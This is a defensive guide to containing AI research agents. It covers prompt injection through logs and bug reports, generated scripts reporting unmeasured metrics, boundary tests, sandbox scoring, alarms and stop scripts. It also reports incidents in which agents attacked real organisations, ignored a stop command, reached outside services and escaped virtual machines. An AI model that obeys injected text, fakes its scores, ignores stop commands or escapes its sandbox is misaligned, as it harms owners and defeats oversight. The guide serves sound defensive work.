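The harm that hostile text in a log can do depends on what the model's reply can cause. In the simplest design, the reply is a new script that runs in the same sandbox, so the text can waste runs or distort conclusions but gains no new access. Many systems let the model do more. If it can also edit files or run commands on the host, hostile text can lead to an action with the owner's rights without any code breaking out of the container.

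Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a similar chain in software development. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents that process bug reports, using three vendors' own repositories and default or recommended settings. An agent read a report, took shell commands from it, got them approved and posted the output in the public discussion. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets this way. Meged blames the combination of approving a command that seems safe and publishing its output by default, two decisions that look reasonable. The article adds that when several stages share a workspace in Codex CLI, a later stage treats an earlier stage's output as trusted context.

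A research agent with a memory can carry such text much further. *AutoResearchClaw* extracts lessons from failed runs and inserts them into the prompts of later ones. A lesson with severity *s* has the weight *w* after Δ*t* days:

*w* = *s* · exp(−ln 2 · Δ*t* / 30)

A lesson's weight halves every 30 days, so after two months it still counts a quarter as much as a new one. If a lesson contains hostile text copied from a log, that text can influence experiments on unrelated topics for weeks. The system also sends its more complex experiments to an external coding agent, and the operator should check which account that agent runs under before letting it read error output.

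Logs can also leak data. An experiment without network access can still print patient records to its log, which the controlling program then sends to the model provider. For confidential data, the controlling program should pass on only numbers and error types, or use a local model.

To reduce these risks, the controlling program can read metrics from a separate JSON file instead of searching the log for them. It can also cut the log to the last few thousand characters, remove control characters and clearly mark the text as program output. This label often keeps a model from following instructions in the log, but it can't guarantee that, because the same model processes both the label and the hostile text. The dependable measure is to give the model that reads logs no tools on the host and to run everything it writes in the sandbox.

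### Where the score comes from

A metrics file that is safe to open can still contain false numbers. Scoring, like the time limit, should be kept out of the experiment script because a model can get a better result by changing any measurement it has access to. In FARS, Tang and colleagues combine the agent's own assessment of its work with a harness check that the experiment's outputs are complete, but a complete file can still report an accuracy that nobody measured.

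In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not let the AI agents do the scoring. Athanor is a system in which agents post-train a language model, which means teaching a raw model to follow instructions and solve problems. In the reported campaign, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked for 104 hours, each with eight GPUs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small public model, and chose the data and training methods themselves.

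Each agent works in a sandbox and sends requests through a single command. A service outside the sandbox queues the training jobs and assigns the GPUs. To have a model scored, the agent submits a checkpoint. A frozen copy of the evaluation program, running outside the sandbox with a separate network view, grades the model's answers by fixed rules or programs. The agent receives only the scores and the scored answers from a development suite of six tasks. A second suite tests the same six abilities with different questions. The operator keeps its existence hidden from the agents and runs it only after the campaign.

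The second suite is needed because agents that see their scored answers can tune a model to those questions. The team's model rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the development suite and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden one. The official version of the same model scored 66.5 and 47.9. If the gain had come only from memorised development questions, the hidden score would not have risen this way. The system also removes training text that overlaps with either suite, and tells the agents only how many rows it removed.

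Outside scoring does not prevent lucky results. The agents scored 23 of their best models more than once, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. The average difference was only 0.4 points, but any agent that keeps the best of many runs has this bias, even when nothing has tampered with the scorer. Scoring the selected model again, preferably on fresh data, corrects most of it.

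The `report_metric()` function in *AutoResearchClaw*'s read-only metrics module records whatever number a script passes to it, so a script can skip the test and report an accuracy of 0.97. It doesn't need to alter the module in memory to do this, though it probably can, as described earlier.

| | Athanor | AutoResearchClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the experiment hands over | A trained model | A number |
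| Where the calculation takes place | In an evaluator outside the sandbox | In the generated script |
| What false result generated code could produce | A model fitted to the known questions | Any value |
| Further checks | Removal of overlapping text, hidden second suite | Search for fixed values in the code, comparison of the paper with recorded values |

AutoResearchClaw's further checks still help with a different problem, a language model inventing numbers while writing the paper. The system stores every reported value in a registry and rejects a draft if a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match in the registry. When the developers switched verification off, more papers seemed acceptable, but several contained values that no experiment had recorded. The check doesn't verify that a recorded value is correct or meaningful. The paper with identical zeros for all eight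 methods passed because the experiment had logged those zeros.

A drawback of Athanor's design is that the evaluator has to load a checkpoint that an agent made. Loading a full pickle would run the agent's code next to the hidden questions, so anyone copying the design should accept only safetensors files. The evaluator also needs its own sandbox, because grading a programming task means running programs that the trained model wrote. Zhou and colleagues report a single campaign and no deliberate attempt to deceive the evaluator, so the argument for the design depends mainly on where the calculation takes place.

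The owner of the example machine can apply the same principle on a small scale. For an image classifier, the experiment receives the test images without their labels and saves one predicted class per image. A separate program that has the labels then calculates the accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 download includes the test labels, so the owner has to separate them from the images first. The controlling program can measure running time with its own clock. Some values, such as the loss during training, still come from the script itself, and the research agent should record them as unverified.

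### A copy-out procedure for the example machine

The procedure starts only after the container has stopped, so no process can swap a file between the check and the copy.

1. The launcher starts a second container with the same restrictions and a fixed conversion script. It mounts the run folder read-only and one empty output folder with write access.
2. The script turns figures and compiled papers into PNG images, notebooks into text and PyTorch checkpoints into safetensors files.
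3. The controlling program copies the permitted files from the output folder to `/srv/experiments/results` and gives them names of its own choosing.
4. Everything else stays in the run folder until the owner deletes it.

A hostile checkpoint could take over the conversion script, so the controlling program has to check the converted files as strictly as any others.

| Permitted file | Size cap | Check |
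|---|---|---|
| `metrics.json` | 100 KB | Only expected names, each with a finite number |
| `predictions.csv` | 10 MB | One line per test image, each with a valid class |
| `log.txt` | 1 MB | Valid text; control characters removed |
| Up to 20 PNG images | 5 MB each | Valid PNG header and image dimensions within a limit |
| `model.safetensors` | 1 GB | Header matches the file size |
| `source.txt`, with all code and LaTeX | 1 MB | Valid text; control characters removed |

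One run can bring back at most about 1.1 GB, so a hundred runs can take up to about 110 GB of the machine's 600 GB. The short list of allowed files is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would have to include every settings file that any tool on the host might run. Choosing the file names on the host also prevents a result from arriving as `conftest.py`.

The copying code must refuse links. It also has to refuse named pipes, which look like files but can keep a reader waiting forever. In Python on Linux, the central part takes a few lines:

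```
fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK,
             dir_fd=output_folder)
info = os.fstat(fd)
if not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) or info.st_size > limit:
    raise ValueError("refused: " + name)
```

`O_NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if the name is a symbolic link, and `O_NONBLOCK` stops it from waiting on a pipe. The code then reads from `fd` instead of opening the file by name again. The list has no folders, so a symbolic link higher up in a path can't redirect the copy.

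The administrator creates one more account, `viewer`, which can read the results but not change them. It has no SSH key, cloud token or browser logins and is not in the `docker` group, and a firewall rule blocks its network access. The owner should use `viewer` in a separate login session because, on desktops that use the older X11 display system, a program that `viewer` starts in the owner's session could record what the owner types in other windows.

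Occasionally the owner will need a file that is not on the list, such as an interactive chart. They should open a copy in the `viewer` account, because that account holds no keys and a hostile page opened there can't send anything out. The owner should rerun the night's best script only through the launcher, and only a person who has read the code changes should add them to a project on the host.

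## Testing the boundary and deciding what may run unattended

In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A script that tried to open one connection would have revealed this before the first run.

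A missing option or a software update can also remove a limit on the example machine unnoticed, because the experiments will keep working. The operator should therefore test the boundary before each series of unattended runs.

### Five harmless tests

A person writes a fixed test script, and the launcher starts it with the same command and account as a generated script. Before the run, the owner saves a random marker string as a dummy key file in the `.ssh` folder and puts the same string in one of the controlling program's environment variables.

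| Test | What the script does | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write outside the working folder | Tries to create an empty file with a unique name in `/data`, `/usr` and the owner's home folder | An error each time, and no such file on the host | A faulty clean-up command could delete the contents of that folder |
| Read the dummy key | Tries the key's full path, then searches the mounted folders and its own environment variables for the marker | No match | The real keys are probably exposed too |
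| Open a connection | Looks up a domain name, then tries an outside address, the host's local address and the Docker socket | Every attempt fails | The code can send out any data it can read, or use the service it reached |
| Exceed the memory cap | Fills memory in steps of 1 GB and stops by itself at 16 GB | The kernel kills it at about 14 GB | One script could exhaust the machine |
| Outlive the time limit | Starts a helper in its own process group; both write the time to a file every second | The file stops growing within seconds of the limit, and the container is gone | The launcher stopped only its own `docker run` command or some of the processes |

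For the last test, the operator shortens the time limit to 30 seconds and changes nothing else. The memory test has to write to the memory it requests, because Linux doesn't count reserved but unused memory toward the limit. It should also print the amount after each step, because a container killed for exceeding its memory limit returns the same exit code (137) as one killed at the time limit.

The test script should also do some things that must succeed, such as saving a report in `/work`, reading a dataset and finding the GPU, because a script that crashes on its first line also reads no keys and opens no connections. The launcher should treat a missing report as a failure. On the host, the owner checks that the dummy key is readable and the internet connection works.

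The quick probe that AFS runs at start-up is enough between campaigns. The full set is worth repeating after an update to the kernel, Docker or the GPU driver, and after any new exception to the policy.

If all five tests pass, the limits held against these particular attempts. The tests would still pass if the kernel had a flaw that let code escape the container.

### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

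The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has to choose a boundary for each evaluation it runs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code.
- Host: how well the set-up prevents the model from escaping to the host or damaging it.
- Network: which other systems the model can contact, including the internet.

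A strong setting on one axis doesn't make up for a weak one on another. Experiments have to execute code, so a research agent can't gain much from the tooling axis and depends on the other two.

The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, a Kubernetes plugin creates and removes containers as demand changes, and a Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, much as a controlling program should. AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect's code, and says it is working on this. A research agent's controlling program faces the same risk whenever it reads results.

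AISI says it uses the whole toolkit internally and has helped METR, Apollo Research and a US government centre adopt the sandboxes. Its main current concern is accidental damage by agents, but it also runs evaluations that test whether a model can escape.

### Scoring three set-ups

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) offers a more detailed scheme. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates each layer's strength from 0 to 4 and its granularity from 0 to 3.

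| Score | Strength | Granularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | No control |
| 1 | The code can ignore or bypass the limit | On or off |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, and the operator can change it | Lists of what to permit or block |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Rules that depend on the content of each request |
| 4 | Hardware separates the code from the resource, or the resource doesn't exist inside | – |

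*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives the full rules and typical scores for common mechanisms. The scores below are this reference's own, derived from those rules without testing. The process directory belongs to an ordinary child process with a filtered environment and a time limit. The container is the one configured for the example machine, with packages prepared earlier, while online. The virtual machine uses Kata Containers or Firecracker, receives copies of its inputs and has no network. Each cell shows strength before the decimal point and granularity after it.

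| Layer | Process directory under the host user | Container with an offline phase | Separate virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Resource limits | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Files | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Network | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Credentials | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Control over actions | – | – | – |
| Records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The process directory gets a 1 for its time limit because the code can stop the controlling program that enforces it. A container with no network card would normally score 4 for its network, but under the taxonomy no layer can score higher than the compute isolation it depends on. The same rule lowers the container's file score from 3 to 2.

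The container's compute score is debatable because Docker applies a seccomp filter by default. In the taxonomy, a plain container scores 2, and namespaces with a seccomp filter score 3. A score of 3 would mean the container is fully protected against escape, which is hard to believe because every container shares the host's kernel and GPU driver. The taxonomy's advice is to choose the lower score when in doubt.

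The taxonomy also uses the strengths to determine whether a set-up addresses each of seven threats. The process directory addresses none of them, even partly. The container fully addresses data theft, movement to other systems and exhaustion of the machine, and partly addresses malicious packages, destructive commands, lasting changes and escape. The virtual machine does better only on escape. These ratings are derived mechanically, and some are odd. For example, the container and the virtual machine are both rated as only partly protected against deleting remote data, although neither has a network connection to delete it through.

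The fingerprint is most useful for finding a neglected layer. With an open network and a cloud token, the virtual machine still scores 4 on its first three layers but 0 on network and credentials. georgebuilds calls this combination the most common set-up and says it gives "a false sense of security".

georgebuilds has scored 26 products and describes version 1.0 as awaiting community review. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, nearly all of those scores come from documentation and not from hands-on tests. The project also provides a test program, `ast-probe`, which runs inside a sandbox and scores it. It tests access without deleting anything and doesn't log the values of secrets. It can mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for an unprotected process, and it can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, so it supplements the five tests but doesn't replace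 them.

### What to record

All three set-ups score 1 for records because they keep little more than the exit code and the printed output. At a 2, both isolated set-ups would fully address malicious packages under the taxonomy's rules. This requires a log of every command, file operation and tool call. Narasimha recommends linking each request, model call, tool call and approval in a single trace. On the example machine, the run number can serve as the link between these records:

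- the script, its hash and the model request that produced it
- the image digest, the launcher's settings and the result of the start-up probe
- the start and end times, the exit code, the peak memory use and any limit that ended the run
- packages requested, calls made through the relay and their cost
- the names, sizes and hashes of the files copied out
- each change to the policy, and who made it.

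The records belong in a folder that neither `experiment` nor the controlling program can change. Linux's audit system can add records of the programs that `experiment` starts and the files it changes. Logging every file it reads would produce an unmanageable amount of data, because a training script can open thousands of images. The host's audit system can't record activity inside a virtual machine, so those records have to come from the guest, where hostile code could falsify them.

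### What should raise an alarm

Records help during an unattended night only if something acts on them. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to the package server's message board in late May but did nothing until the server crashed in early July. Each alarm should therefore trigger an automatic response.

Docker's *17,600 Actions* warns that thousands of actions can each look plausible even when the agent has drifted from its task. Docker recommends evaluating actions in bursts and sequences, and containing them at machine speed. It sells tools for this, but the advice suits research agents, because a single failed script is normal and a problem may only become visible after something like twenty similar failures in a row.

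| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The start-up probe or a boundary test fails | No further runs start |
| A program that the owner doesn't recognise reads the dummy key | Everything stops, and the owner replaces the real keys |
| A process or file of `experiment` turns up outside the permitted places | Everything stops |
| The controlling program records the same refusal in five runs in a row | The project pauses until the owner has looked |
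| The relay reaches its spending cap | The relay refuses further calls, and the project pauses |
| One script reaches a memory or time limit | None; the model receives an ordinary error message |

The dummy key is useful here because no legitimate program needs it. The audit system can report every attempt to open it, although the owner has to exclude backup software. The owner can start with a figure of five refusals and adjust it after a few nights.

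### Who can stop a run

Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent delete messages from her inbox in bulk. She told it to stop from her phone, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer. A message to the agent works only if the agent reads it and complies, so a stop command should act on the processes directly.

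It should also not depend on the agent's permission system. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to end it. The automatic permission check had allowed the process to start but blocked Claude's command to stop it.

On the example machine, the administrator can run the controlling program as a system service and put the stop command in a script that only root can edit:

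```
systemctl stop research-agent.service
systemctl stop 'experiment@*.service'
docker ps -q --filter name=run- | xargs -r docker kill
systemctl stop relay.service
```

The controlling program has to stop first, or it may start another run. The services need a short `TimeoutStopSec`, because systemd often waits 90 seconds before killing a program that doesn't exit when told to stop. The script also has to cancel any jobs on a cluster or a rented server.

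A `sudo` rule can let a colleague run only the stop script from a separate account. The owner should test the script from a phone in the first hour of a campaign, when stopping would lose little work. The campaign also needs a fixed end time in case nobody is available to stop it.

### Is isolation enough?

The incidents of summer 2026 started a dispute about how far isolation can be trusted. In the TechRadar article, the chief executive of Coder, which sells workspaces for developers and AI agents, argues that OpenAI's sandbox was poorly built and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome.

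Much of the evidence on that incident supports this. The package server's internet access and shared login were both matters of configuration. Green adds that after the crash in July, OpenAI rebuilt the server without patching a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but does not consider the problem of controlling more capable agents solved. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who started Meta's team for testing cyber capabilities and has since co-founded a security company, says the industry knew this could happen and failed to take basic measures. The evidence is incomplete, however. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's sandbox with the taxonomy, but the public reports do not cover its resource limits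 or file restrictions, or name its isolation mechanism.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times. Poor configuration does not explain the results, since one escape came after Dinaburg had updated the host and rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses Dinaburg's conclusion without adding a test.

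This test used one machine, and Dinaburg had asked the model to escape. A research agent comparing learning rates has not been asked to do that, so the result is weak evidence about everyday coding errors. It is highly relevant to a capable model acting against its instructions, and it means that a strength of 4 is not a guarantee.

Green raises a different problem, that agents can influence each other even when their sandboxes are intact. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that the instructions OpenAI's agents left each other on the package server changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal agents connected by email or chat would create the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by itself. This is still a prediction, and Green says nobody has yet seen a self-replicating prompt injection outside tests. A research agent's memory can similarly carry instructions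 from one run to the next, even if each run is isolated.

OpenAI says containment needs to be combined with other protections. *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that changes a formatting tool inside a project folder where it has permission to write. If the user's editor runs that tool whenever a file is saved, the changed code runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to make such misuse less likely, and has added automatic monitoring since the Hugging Face attack.

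The example is sound, and Pillar Security's findings confirm that such files get past real sandboxes. But for a research agent, the copy-out procedure blocks this route regardless of the model's intentions. The evidence for training comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, which found far fewer attacks under Codex's normal instructions and controls. Monitoring has a mixed record. Staff did not stop the agents after the early warnings, but Green reports that in September, OpenAI caught an agent using domain name lookups to reach an outside chatbot and paused further training runs. The connection test includes such a lookup.

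Narasimha is stricter, requiring every control to hold even if an attacker completely directs the model. This is the right standard for designing the boundary. Training can still help by making a harmful action less likely, while containment limits the damage the action can do, which Anthropic calls the "blast radius". An operator usually can't retrain the model or measure how often it will misbehave, but can check and improve the containment.

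### What may run unattended

Isolation helps least when the task is to change something outside the isolated environment. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Its example is a gym's booking agent that was allowed to call the booking system but was not limited in whose reservations it could act on. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a separate approval for each action that would break the isolation rules, because one approval that covers later actions is not an adequate control. The same rule suits changes to outside systems, so experiments that make them should not run unattended.

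In the table, "yes" assumes that the five tests have passed, the automatic responses are active and somebody can use the stop script.

| Work | Minimum boundary | Unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code in a process directory under the host user | None | No; a person reads each script and watches the run |
| Training or analysis with approved packages and public data | Offline container with an unrelated user ID | Yes |
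| The same work with confidential data | The same container; only numbers and error types go to an outside model | Yes |
| Experiments that call a paid model | The same container with a socket to the relay, and no confidential data | Yes, up to the spending cap |
| Unreviewed packages, or documents from strangers | Virtual machine or separate computer, offline during the run | Yes, if the owner opens results only after the copy-out checks |
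| Experiments that need the internet while they run | Separate computer without private data or valuable keys, behind an allowlist | Only for short runs, with somebody ready to respond |
| Changing or deleting data on outside systems, or contacting people | Narrow credentials in addition to isolation | No; a person approves each action |
| Searching for software flaws, or using a model trained to do so | Dedicated hardware with no route to other systems | No; somebody watches throughout and can cut the power |
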